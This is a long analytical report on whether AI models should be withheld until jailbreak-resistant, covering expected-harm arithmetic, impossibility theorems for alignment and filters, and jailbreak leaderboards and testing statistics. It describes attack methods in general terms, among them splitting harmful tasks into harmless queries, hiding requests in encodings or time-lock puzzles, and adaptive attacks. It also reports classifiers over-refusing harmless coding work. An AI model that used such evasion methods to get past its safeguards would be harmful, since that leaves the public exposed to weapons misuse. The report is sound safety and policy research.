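The 500 deaths are an average across possible outcomes. The chance of any additional attack is about 5%, so by far the most likely outcome is that nobody dies. A few years without an attack would therefore be weak evidence that the release had been safe.

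Now suppose the company improves the safeguards until each group is a tenth as likely to find a jailbreak, and then builds a more capable successor.

| Model | Attackers | Chance of a jailbreak | Added chance of success | Deaths per attack | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Original with ten times the robustness | 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 50 |
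| Successor, equally robust, with ten times the severity | 10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 500 |

The rise in severity cancels the entire gain in robustness. Gleave (2024) likewise argues in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* that bigger models are harder to exploit but also more valuable to exploit.

If a regulator allowed at most 100 expected deaths, the improved original in the table would pass and the successor would fail, even though both are equally hard to jailbreak. Bar C, a fixed minimum attack cost, would treat the two alike. The argument therefore supports bar D, or a version of bar C in which the required cost rises with the model's capability.

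Bar D, however, needs numbers that nobody has. Testers can estimate the chance of a jailbreak, at least for attackers who resemble them. The number of attackers is largely guesswork, because people who plan such attacks hide it and those who fail may never be discovered. Laboratory trials have struggled to measure uplift, the added chance that an attack succeeds, and past attacks are a poor guide to how many people a new kind of weapon would kill. Clymer and colleagues suggest working from how long an attack would take and how many novices would spend that long on it, which experts can estimate more easily but still only by guessing.

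The uncertainties multiply too. If the number of attackers could be from 1 to 100, and the added chance of success from 0.0001 to 0.01, the original model's expected deaths range from 0.5 to 5,000. The formula also treats the inputs as unrelated. Suppose instead that only five of the ten groups can jailbreak the model, and that only those five can use its help, with an added chance of 0.02 each. The averages are unchanged, but the expected deaths double to 1,000.

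### Whether release should wait

Even if all four premises are true, waiting might not help. Schneier (2026) argued in *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* that the US government's action against Fable 5 would achieve little, because the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, not any one model. Schneier thinks a real solution would take collective action that is not possible at present.

Supporters of a requirement mostly accept that a company that waits alone loses customers to those that don't, and they conclude that the rule must bind every developer. Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both said they want to stop, but will do so only if everyone else does. They were discussing loss of control over AI, not jailbreaks, but the competitive pressure is the same. Their position suggests that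 some companies might welcome a common rule, though it is not evidence that governments could agree on one.

The premises also support withholding only the dangerous capability, which may be a small part of what a model can do. Anthropic reached this conclusion about biology after reviewing its misuse cases, writing that "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" is through programmes for trusted users. Its reason was that classifiers cannot reliably detect a skilled scientist's intent, not that they can be jailbroken. Even a classifier that nobody could trick would either block useful research or let some dangerous work through.

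### The incentive to invest

A binding requirement could also make safeguards improve faster. A company that is free to release its model regardless gains little from the last, most expensive improvements, because outsiders bear most of the harm those improvements would prevent. If it could not release the model until the safeguards held, every week of delay would cost it sales, so it would have a strong reason to put more staff and computing power into the problem.

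This works only if effort makes models more robust. If they became robust just by getting smarter, the quickest remedy would be to build the next model, and a requirement that slowed development could do harm. Davies found that the gains in robustness had come mainly from companies' targeted investment, not from smarter models. Earlier experiments on small models, which Gleave described in 2024, gave similar results. Making a spam filter about a thousand times larger cut the success rate of attacks from around 90% to 10%, but on some other tasks size made little difference. Training models on examples of attacks was far more efficient. Each doubling of the computing power used for that training doubled the computing power an attacker needed, although the defender still used far more in total. FAR.AI reached a similar view of today's models, reporting that every weakness it found in its 2026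 tests belonged to a known class of attack for which defences already exist.

Effort does improve safeguards, but that doesn't prove companies need a binding rule before they will make it. Anthropic credits its own safety policy for its better classifiers, and other companies may have been worried about their reputations or lawsuits. Barton-Cooper and Gleave compare two ways of reporting jailbreaks to Anthropic. Researchers who report jailbreaks related to chemical or biological weapons must be accepted into a closed programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Those who report hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 can use an open programme that requires neither, which Anthropic set up after the government's intervention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the risks in biology are no less severe. This suggests that companies respond to a credible threat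 to a product, though it is only one example and concerns how a company receives reports, not how well its safeguards work.

The incentive also depends on whether companies can reach the bar. Under bar A, a company would gain nothing by raising the cost of a jailbreak from $500 to $50,000, because its model would fail either way. It might do better to spend the money lobbying against the rule. A minimum attack cost would give the company a reason to keep improving its safeguards until they meet the requirement.

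Companies will also tend to fix whatever the test measures. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the UK Institute reported in GPT-5.6, but the Institute expected further testing to find similar ones. A requirement based on a fixed list of attacks would reward that kind of patching. A regulator would have to keep paying skilled people to look for attacks the company has not seen in order to reward deeper improvements.

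## Whether full robustness is possible

Bar A requires that nobody can jailbreak a model, even narrowly. If no developer can meet it, it amounts to a ban on release. A model that refused every request would meet it, so the claim that jailbreaks will persist applies only to models that remain useful.

Since 2023, researchers have tried to determine mathematically whether full robustness is possible. A proof that every useful model has some jailbreak would rule out bar A. To rule out bar C, a minimum attack cost, the proof would also have to show that attackers can find the jailbreak at low cost, and none of the main results does that.

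### Behaviour that training makes rare

Safety training teaches a model to refuse, but it may leave the ability to comply in place. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked whether making a bad behaviour rare is enough. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P, the probability that the model gives to any stretch of text, is a weighted mix of a badly behaved source, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊. The weight of P₋ before anyone types anything is α, which training makes small. A prompt that is much more likely under P₋ than under P₊ raises the weight of P₋, because it is evidence that the text comes from P₋.

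The proof needs the two sources to stay distinguishable, so that each sentence drawn from P₋ raises the logarithm of the odds in its favour by at least β on average. Behaviour gets a score from −1 to +1, and the bad source's average never rises above some negative score γ. Wolf and colleagues prove that, whenever α is above zero, some prompt pushes the whole model's average below γ + ε, for any margin ε. The prompt needs only this many sentences:

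(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If β is 5, the low end of the range they estimated for Meta's Llama models, each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by about 148. If α is one in a million, three sentences turn odds of a million to one against into roughly three to one in favour, and a fourth makes them nearly 500 to one. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives 3.5 sentences. If more training made the behaviour a million times rarer, cutting α to one in a trillion, the formula would give 6.3, an increase of fewer than three sentences. Having the model write 1,000 answers and keeping the best-behaved one adds only about 1.4 sentences.

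Wolf and colleagues also tried this on a version of Llama 2, and a few sentences were enough to change its behaviour. But they tested attitudes, such as agreeableness, and scored one sentence at a time. This is very different from getting a model to produce a correct technical procedure with dozens of steps. They also took their prompts from a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly, as a substitute for P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model.

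The formula limits the length of the prompt, but a short prompt can still be hard to find, just as an eight-character password can be hard to guess. The theorem also does not apply to behaviours with an α of exactly zero, which might be the case for a model that never learned the dangerous material. It covers only the model itself, without any classifiers around it.

In *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) argue that training and filters together will still let some harmful output through if training only changes how likely each answer is and the filters have limited computing power. In their tests, the rate of harmful answers fell as they gave the filters more queries, then levelled off above zero for every model and type of filter. However, they used keywords to decide which answers were harmful, and most of their filters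 relied on similarly simple rules. Keywords can mark a harmless answer as harmful, so part of the remaining rate may be labelling error.

### Filters that judge meaning

A filter has to work out what a text means or what a program would do. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) connects this task to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

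A program could search for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and delete the user's files if it finds one. A filter could clear this program only by proving that no such number exists. Running the program would not help, because the search might never end.

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) consider a model that could produce any finite text. They show that a guard that blocks every forbidden text and passes every permitted one exists if and only if some algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden. An algorithm can check a text for banned phrases, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it deletes files. When no algorithm can decide which texts are forbidden, any guard that blocks all of them must also block infinitely many permitted texts.

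Despite the theorem, a perfect guard exists in principle for real models, because they stop at a length limit and so have a finite number of possible answers. There may be no practical way to build one. The theorem also sets no minimum for the average error, since the mistakes could all fall on texts that nobody asks for.

Attackers look for the guard's mistakes. Suppose, with invented figures, that one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker who gets past the guard 1% of the time and does $1 billion of damage each time. The expected loss is at least $1,000 per use, no matter how rarely the guard errs on ordinary traffic. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend writing rules that set a tolerated error rate against a stated adversary, rather than rules that require a system never to produce something.

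They also identify a way around the theorem. If the rule forbids an action, a monitor that sees every action and can stop it enforces the rule perfectly. The monitor can wait until the program above tries to delete a file, so it doesn't need to predict whether the program ever will. An AI company can do this for software agents on its own servers, but not for code that an attacker has copied onto another computer.

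Glukhov and colleagues prove a second theorem that holds even for answers of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answers into any reversible code, that the user may know a code the filter doesn't, and that a forbidden text is still forbidden when encoded. Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the answers must permit all of them or none.

A wartime censor has the same difficulty. "The weather in Lisbon is fine" could mean "the ship sails tonight" if the writer and reader had agreed on that beforehand, and so could any other sentence. To stop every secret message, a censor who could see only the letters would have to stop all mail.

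But an AI company also sees the instructions. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their all-or-nothing result does not apply to filters that read requests along with answers, as the newer classifier from Cunningham and colleagues does. They argue that judging requests is also undecidable, but that argument rests on Rice's theorem and has the same limits. They did not study filters that examine a model's internal workings.

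Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Defense Trilemma* that a defence that rewrites suspicious prompts before the model sees them cannot have three properties at once: leaving every safe prompt unchanged, making every prompt safe, and being continuous, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites. They checked the proof by computer.

Suppose every prompt is a point on a line from 0 to 1, its position is its danger score, and everything below 0.5 is safe. The defence leaves safe prompts such as 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged. If it makes no sudden jumps, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, and 0.5 is not safe. That is only one borderline prompt, but a whole region of clearly unsafe prompts gets through if the danger rises steeply enough beyond the threshold.

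A classifier that refuses a request makes the kind of sudden jump that the theorem excludes. Bhatt and colleagues list blocking classifiers, output filters, safety training and human review among the defences they do not cover. These are the main defences for hosted models, so the theorem has little bearing on whether such models can be robust.

### Filters weaker than the model

Companies want filters that cost much less to run than the model itself. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that such filters can leave a gap that no amount of training will close.

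Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In a toy version, the maker picks two prime numbers, 7 and 11, and publishes only their product, 77. The solver must start from 2 and square ten times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77, which gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker can take a shortcut by using the primes. Dividing 2¹⁰ by 60, which is (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use far larger primes and far more squarings, and cryptographers believe that nobody without the primes can speed up the work, even with many computers.

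Ball and colleagues show that if such puzzles exist, then for any source of sufficiently varied innocent prompts, there is a model, and a way of writing harmful prompts for it, such that no filter running much faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The harmful request is hidden in ordinary-looking text as a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't.

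The theorem proves only that at least one such model can exist. Ball and colleagues built their model to look for these puzzles and obey what it finds, and they accept that its behaviour may be contrived. They did not show that any existing model behaves this way, or estimate the resources an attack on one would require. The theorem also exempts filters about as powerful as the model, so a company can narrow the gap between filter and model by paying for more powerful filters.

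A companion theorem covers filters on answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. In this case, the harm is hidden in a puzzle that only an idealised judge can solve. An attacker who wants instructions must be able to read them, so the result applies better to plans with unforeseen consequences than to weapons recipes.

Ball and colleagues defend their contrived model by pointing to cryptography, where weaknesses that looked artificial have later led to real attacks. Experts had considered one flaw in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network a theoretical curiosity before thieves used it to take more than $60 million in 2016. This is a good reason not to rely solely on a filter that uses little compute, but it doesn't show that every filter will fail or be easy to defeat.

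Ball and colleagues conclude that good judgement has to be part of the model, and Wolf and colleagues show that good behaviour trained into a model can be prompted away. Each result concerns one kind of safeguard on its own, under its own assumptions, and neither covers a model that has both kinds, so the two results together don't show that nothing works.

### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

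Even a filter that never made a mistake would let some misuse through. Glukhov and colleagues observed in 2023 that a harmful task can often be split into parts that are each acceptable. A filter that checks one conversation at a time can't detect the task if those parts are spread across several conversations.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes jailbreaks, in which an attacker forces a model to give a forbidden answer, from attacks in which someone collects permitted answers and infers the forbidden one from them. Making a model more robust to jailbreaks does not prevent this inference.

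Suppose an assistant must never reveal a secret number between 1 and 8, but will answer yes-or-no questions about it. Three answers are enough to find the number, since each can halve the possibilities, though no single answer reveals it. The assistant can protect the secret only by limiting the total information it reveals, perhaps by leaving some answers blank at random. Glukhov and colleagues prove that such a defence always makes the model less useful, because honest users need some of the same facts.

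They also measured the leak, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry. A small model questioned a larger one that had filters on both its inputs and its answers. The score for each question was

p(after) × log [p(after) / p(before)]

where p is the probability that the small model gives to the correct answer before and after the questioning. A rise from 10% to 90% therefore counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, although both are ninefold. In one comparison on biology, piecemeal questioning scored 0.59 on average, against 0.28 for a common automated jailbreak, and it set off the filters less often.

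Picking the right answer from a short list is much easier than building a weapon. According to the 2023 paper, the user must also know which parts to ask for and how to put them together, so the approach suits experts better than novices. The trade-off theorem doesn't quantify how much usefulness a company would have to give up in a particular field. The loss might be small for a narrow weapons topic, where few honest users need the component facts, but it is probably much larger for hacking, where many of the parts are everyday programming.

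### Requests that the text cannot settle

People who discuss jailbreaks often conflate two problems. The first is that attackers can get a filter to misclassify a plainly harmful request and let it through. Better filters can reduce this. The second is that some requests are harmful from one person and useful from another, even when the filter correctly classifies what is being asked.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people send a model identical requests to find security flaws in a piece of server software. Of these people, 990 maintain the software and ten want to break into it. A filter that reads only the text cannot distinguish the two groups, so to stop all ten attackers it must also refuse all 990 defenders. Refusing half the requests at random would turn away about 495 defenders and still help about five attackers. Blocking all the requests is the better policy only if helping one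 attacker does more than 99 times as much harm as helping one defender does good.

A more accurate filter would not change those numbers. The company needs to know who is asking, and the prompt is poor evidence of that because an attacker can claim to be a defender. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren’t a Thing*, Goertzel proposes using evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified identity or proof that the user controls the code in question.

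Leaving the dangerous part out of an answer can also help. Goertzel, an AI researcher, suggests that a model asked to secure some code could supply the repair and a test for it, but leave out the steps for exploiting the flaw. This is better than a flat refusal, though a skilled attacker can sometimes work out the flaw from the repair.

The two problems also call for different judgements when something goes wrong. If a tester gets a model to find a software flaw, the filter may have failed, or the company may have drawn its line through an area where many requests are legitimate. Anthropic classes finding security flaws as ambiguous and has Fable 5's classifiers block it. After the company strengthened those classifiers in June 2026, they flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Amer and colleagues warn against treating such refusals as safe errors, since a blocked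 answer might have been the one a defender needed to spot a weakness, though they do not claim to have found a case.

### What practitioners expect

Anthropic doubts that full robustness is possible. It expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some narrow harmful ones. It aims to make serious jailbreaks hard to develop, and to find and fix them before criminals find them. Glukhov and colleagues, independent researchers with no model to sell, hold a similar view. They think that better filters can make attacks harder, but that companies should stop treating misuse as a solvable machine-learning problem. They would borrow from computer security, where engineers assume that some users and inputs are hostile and limit what those can reach.

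Goertzel agrees that no model can resist every jailbreak, but thinks a different design could come much closer. Goertzel first argues that a company should judge its safeguards against a whole campaign of attempts, because repeated attempts make a success more likely. If each attempt independently has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts and a 95% chance in 3,000. A campaign may also include many prompts that are harmless on their own.

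In Goertzel's design, the model writes its answer into a quarantine, where several independent checkers examine it. They translate the answer into a formal description of what it would enable someone to do, and run any code in isolation. Any one checker can raise an alarm, and the system treats whatever the checkers cannot analyse as dangerous. Goertzel wants different groups to build the checkers, because those trained inside one company are likely to miss the same problems.

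This is a sensible way to handle failures, since confusion leads to a refusal rather than a leak. But the theorem of Amer and colleagues still applies. A guard that blocks everything it can't verify will block a lot of harmless work, though how much is hard to determine. Goertzel promotes a particular reasoning system for the job but gives no test results for the whole design.

Others offer mathematical guarantees. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a theoretical analysis of smoothing, a family of defences that typically run several altered copies of a prompt and combine the results. It also reports that its version works against attacks that adapt to the defence. Such a guarantee covers a specified defence under specified conditions, so it doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. Its practical value depends on whether real attacks meet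 those conditions.

### Ciphers and ordinary software

Cryptographers estimate a cipher's work factor, the amount of computing an attacker would need to break it, and rarely promise that nobody ever will. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying them all at a trillion per second would take around ten billion billion years. A lucky guess could succeed at once, but nobody withholds a cipher for that reason.

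Bar C applies the same idea to jailbreaks, but the defender is in a much weaker position. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the attacker's work and adds almost none for the defender, whereas in Gleave's small-model experiments the defender's work rose in step with the attacker's. Estimates of how much work a jailbreak takes are also based on what testers have managed so far rather than on a well-studied mathematical problem, so a new technique could suddenly lower them.

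Even in cryptography, estimates of how long an attack will take can be badly wrong. *Physical Time-Lock Puzzles* (2026) mentions a puzzle that was meant to stay secure until 2034 but was solved in 2019. A company that relies on attacks taking a minimum amount of effort would need a wide margin and frequent retesting.

Ordinary software is a closer comparison. Amer and colleagues cite a proof from the 1980s that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it is a virus. Antivirus software is still useful because it catches many of the viruses people actually write. Companies also release operating systems and browsers knowing they contain undiscovered flaws, and fix the flaws as people find them.

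Engineers can sometimes prove that a program is correct. Amer and colleagues cite an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls a computer, which researchers have mathematically proved correct. Rice's theorem does not forbid this, since it rules out a method that works for every program, not a proof about a particular one. But the researchers had a precise description of what the kernel should do. Without a formal definition of a harmful answer, they would have nothing equally exact to prove about a chatbot.

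A programmer who finds the faulty line behind a software flaw can often remove the flaw completely, but a company that retrains a classifier on a reported jailbreak may still miss close variants, as the UK AI Security Institute expected with GPT-5.6.

Releasing first and repairing later also depends on being able to recover. Goertzel argues that recovery is usually possible in software because a victim can detect a break-in, fix the flaw and be harder to attack next time, and because the skill used to find a flaw also helps to fix it. But nobody can patch a pathogen after its release, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The comparison with ordinary software is therefore a much stronger argument for tolerating some jailbreaks in cybersecurity than in biology.

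## How robust current safeguards are

Nobody can promise that a useful model will never be jailbroken, so testers measure how hard a model is to jailbreak. Most report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or requests that get a harmful answer. Others estimate the resources an attack takes. The same model can look much more robust by one measure than by the other.

### Success rates and attack costs

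Two hypothetical models face the same list of ten jailbreak techniques, each of which costs $100 to try. The first technique works on model P, while model Q resists the first nine and fails on the tenth. In both cases, the technique that works gets the model to comply with 90% of harmful requests, so a tester who reports the best technique's success rate gives both models 90%. But an attacker who works down the list pays $100 to break P and $1,000 to break Q. A tester who stopped after five techniques would report 90% for P and zero for Q.

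A jailbreak success rate means little unless we know how many tries were allowed. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports success rates of up to 88% within five turns of conversation. In that test, a model that always gave in on the sixth turn would have had a jailbreak success rate of 0%.

FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that low-skill attackers could get past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous version still worked on V4-Pro without changes.

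A low success rate can also be a bad sign, because a model that refused everything would score zero. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tries to correct for this in an index it launched in December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses, including some that use common jailbreak techniques, with the share of similar but harmless requests it answers. Refusing harmful requests counts for more. Neither a success rate nor a cost measures how much damage a jailbreak could do. Separate severity scales are meant to measure that, such as the one Ferreira describes in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (2026).

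### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures robustness by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models released six months apart, in 2024 and 2025. The testers broke the first in ten minutes, using an already public attack. The second took them more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and they had to invent a new attack. UK AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

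That is a large improvement, but it was measured on only two models and only with requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended fields. Davies, who works on the Institute's jailbreaking team, described one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biology and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Jailbreaking the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to about five hours. UK AISI also found that some models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

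Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric" and says the team is working on better ones. The team also built more sophisticated attacks each time companies strengthened their safeguards, so the 40-fold rise may understate how much harder the task became for an attacker whose skills had not improved.

Seven hours is still not much. At a hypothetical rate of $200 an hour, an expert would charge $1,400, far below the $30,000 that Clymer and colleagues assume a novice could spend, though the novice would have to find an expert willing to do the work. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, however long the search took.

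### The July 2026 leaderboard

FAR.AI's leaderboard measures robustness in money instead of time. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled another 500 from blocks that tend to work.

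They tried the combinations on four hosted models, using 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Combinations that passed two smaller tests were then tested on all 72 requests in a field, and those that reached the team's 75% threshold counted as universal.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert combinations | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost of finding a first one, by field |
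|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206, with none found in biology |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581, with none found in biology |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every field |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found | Above $14,200 in every field |

FAR.AI's headline claim that the cost of breaking a model varies more than a hundredfold compares $58 for Grok with $14,200 for the two strongest models, but these figures are calculated differently. The $58 is what the team spent divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, whereas the $14,200 is an estimated minimum cost of finding the first one. If we use the last column of the table for every model, the two strongest still cost at least 69 times as much to break as Grok and at least 24 times as much as Gemini.

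Expertise made a big difference on the weaker models. For Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with about 6% of the random ones. For Gemini, the shares were 46% and about 2%. The costs in the table assume random search, so a skilled attacker would need far fewer queries.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* claims that an attack costing $58 worked on Grok 4.5 in every field, but the technical report lists no universal jailbreak for that model in biology. The expert's combinations had included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

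However, the grading may partly explain the biology result. The team checked its automated graders against people's judgements of 600 answers. The graders wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failed attempts, but they missed 23.6% of the successful ones, and a third of those in biology. If they missed a third of successes for every technique, a perfect biology jailbreak would score about 67% and fall short of the 75% bar. The errors can't be quite that uniform, since the team found biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But it was probably harder for a technique to count as a jailbreak in biology than in other fields.

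Successful jailbreaks that the graders missed are a less likely explanation for the clean results of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The people who checked the graders also read 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review counted no successful jailbreaks.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used the same building blocks to define its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered combination of them can reliably make it give usable help with cyberattacks or mass-casualty weapons. Because the attacks are easy to generate automatically, a developer can run thousands of them before release and fix the weaknesses they expose.

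Timm and colleagues mainly recommend adding independent layers of safeguards, such as filters on requests and answers, monitors that read the model's reasoning, and classifiers that examine its internal activity. Such classifiers can be harder to fool than filters that check only text. The team thinks the strongest safeguards it tested resulted from more than a year of work on such layers.

The standard is deliberately low. It requires only what the better-defended companies already do, so it can reveal which companies lag behind but not whether the leaders' safeguards are strong enough for their models' capabilities.

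### Two testers and GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its pre-launch tests, some within hours. These results are compatible because the two teams had different access and used different search methods.

FAR.AI used the model as any paying customer could. Each attack was a fixed text, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and the team did not adjust it to the model's reply. UK AISI's testers could see the classifiers' feedback and the monitoring system's reasoning, which the security company Penligent calls "grey-box access", and could use both to adjust each attack.

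A combination lock shows how much feedback can help. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, so a thief who tries them blindly may need 1,000 attempts. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 30. FAR.AI's $14,200 is a minimum for someone searching blindly through its combinations, but an attacker with a better way to search could spend less.

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which adjust to a system's responses, because they cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. FAR.AI's Adam Gleave said explicitly that this was not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* UK AISI researchers reported in 2026 that an automated attack of this kind could defeat classifiers that companies had already deployed.

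The timing also differed. FAR.AI tested Sol in the week of 13 July, after OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks that UK AISI reported. The Decoder reports that a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final safeguards of the earlier GPT-5.5.

Most serious attackers probably fall between the two teams. They can see when a model refuses and try something else, but they can't read the monitoring system's reasoning. Neither test measures the cost for that kind of attacker, which a rule based on attack cost would need.

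### Later rankings

Rankings since July use different methods but broadly agree on which models are strong. In August, the security company F5 (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last. A later table, F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, ranks the newer Grok 4.7 High third. One vendor's ranking is limited evidence, but it suggests that a developer with weak safeguards can catch up quickly.

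Gray Swan, a company that runs public jailbreaking contests, reports how often single attempts succeed. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists success rates for requests about biological weapons of 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, both from November 2026. In a contest that month covering 24 models, rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

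Attackers can try repeatedly, so even these low rates can give them a good chance of eventually succeeding. If attempts were independent, someone facing a 2.9% rate would have a 50% chance of at least one success after 24 attempts and a 95% chance after 102. At 0.3%, the same chances would take 231 and 997 attempts. A success in Gray Swan's tests isn't necessarily a universal jailbreak, so these figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's.

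Rankings of complete systems can hide a weak layer. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening when the biological classifiers were switched off. Earlier models such as GPT-6 Astra had refused under similar conditions. The versions with full safeguards refused every time, so testing only those would have missed the problem. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test, even without the classifiers.

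### Whether smarter models are harder to jailbreak

UK AISI ran a public contest with Gray Swan and compared models' resistance to attacks with their scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. More capable models did slightly better, but a linear fit to their GPQA scores explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, which tested far more pairings. They had language models attack one another in more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. The attackers used four methods that imitate human persuasion, with up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. The researchers measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

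More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were harder to break. The gap between the two mattered most. Attacks worked well when the attacker was at least as capable as the target, but success fell rapidly once the target was more capable. Capability accounted for about 83% of the variation in how vulnerable the targets were. This figure excludes four early Llama models from Meta, which were much more robust than their capability predicted. Later Llama models lost that advantage. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training can keep a model robust against stronger attackers for longer.

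Differences between the two studies probably explain much of their disagreement. Panfilov and colleagues included very weak models as well as leading ones, and capability is more likely to matter across such a wide range. Most of their targets were open-weight models, so their results are better evidence about trained refusals than about the classifiers that protect the best hosted models. They also used other models as attackers, whereas UK AISI used attacks that people had developed in a contest.

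Panfilov and colleagues predict that human red-teamers will become less effective as models improve. That may be true of people who rely on conversation alone, but attackers can use AI too. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models were four to eight months behind the leading closed ones, so attackers may soon have tools nearly as capable as a new model.

A more capable model can be easier to exploit if its classifiers don't keep up, because it may understand a disguised request that a weaker classifier misses. In a possible example, FAR.AI's random search found more universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 than for the older Grok 4.3. The evidence gives companies little reason to expect the next model to be robust without further work on its safeguards.

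### What a clean test can show

Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts to jailbreak a model and all of them fail. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the probability of 300 failures in a row would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5%. The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the success rate is no higher than about 1%, but they can't rule out a rate just below that. An attacker who made 300 similar attempts at a 1% rate would succeed three times on average.

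Statisticians call the general version the rule of three. If all n attempts fail, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success, and below one in a million would take about three million.

The same rule applies to FAR.AI's search. None of the 1,000 random combinations was universal for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so up to about 0.3% of all possible combinations could be. There are more than 100 million combinations, so there could be some 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The true number may well be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 300,000.

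The arithmetic also holds only if the attempts are independent, and often they aren't. If the 300 attempts were minor variations on 30 ideas, and all the variations on an idea worked or failed together, the testers would have made only 30 independent attempts. The highest plausible success rate would then be about 10%, not 1%.

The 3/n limit applies only to attempts like those the testers made, so a larger sample does not account for attackers who adapt. If someone later invents a technique that works half the time, testers could not have predicted that from 300 failures with older techniques. This is one way a model can withstand a large paid red-teaming programme and still be jailbroken by outside experts, as happened to one of the systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested.

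The safeguards may also change after the test. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 biology prompts that the organisation now runs regularly on a range of models. The same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Most scores were steady between early October and early November 2026, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. This made the model more useful and does not show that its protection weakened, but a pre-launch test would not have detected a change in either direction.

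## The argument against withholding models

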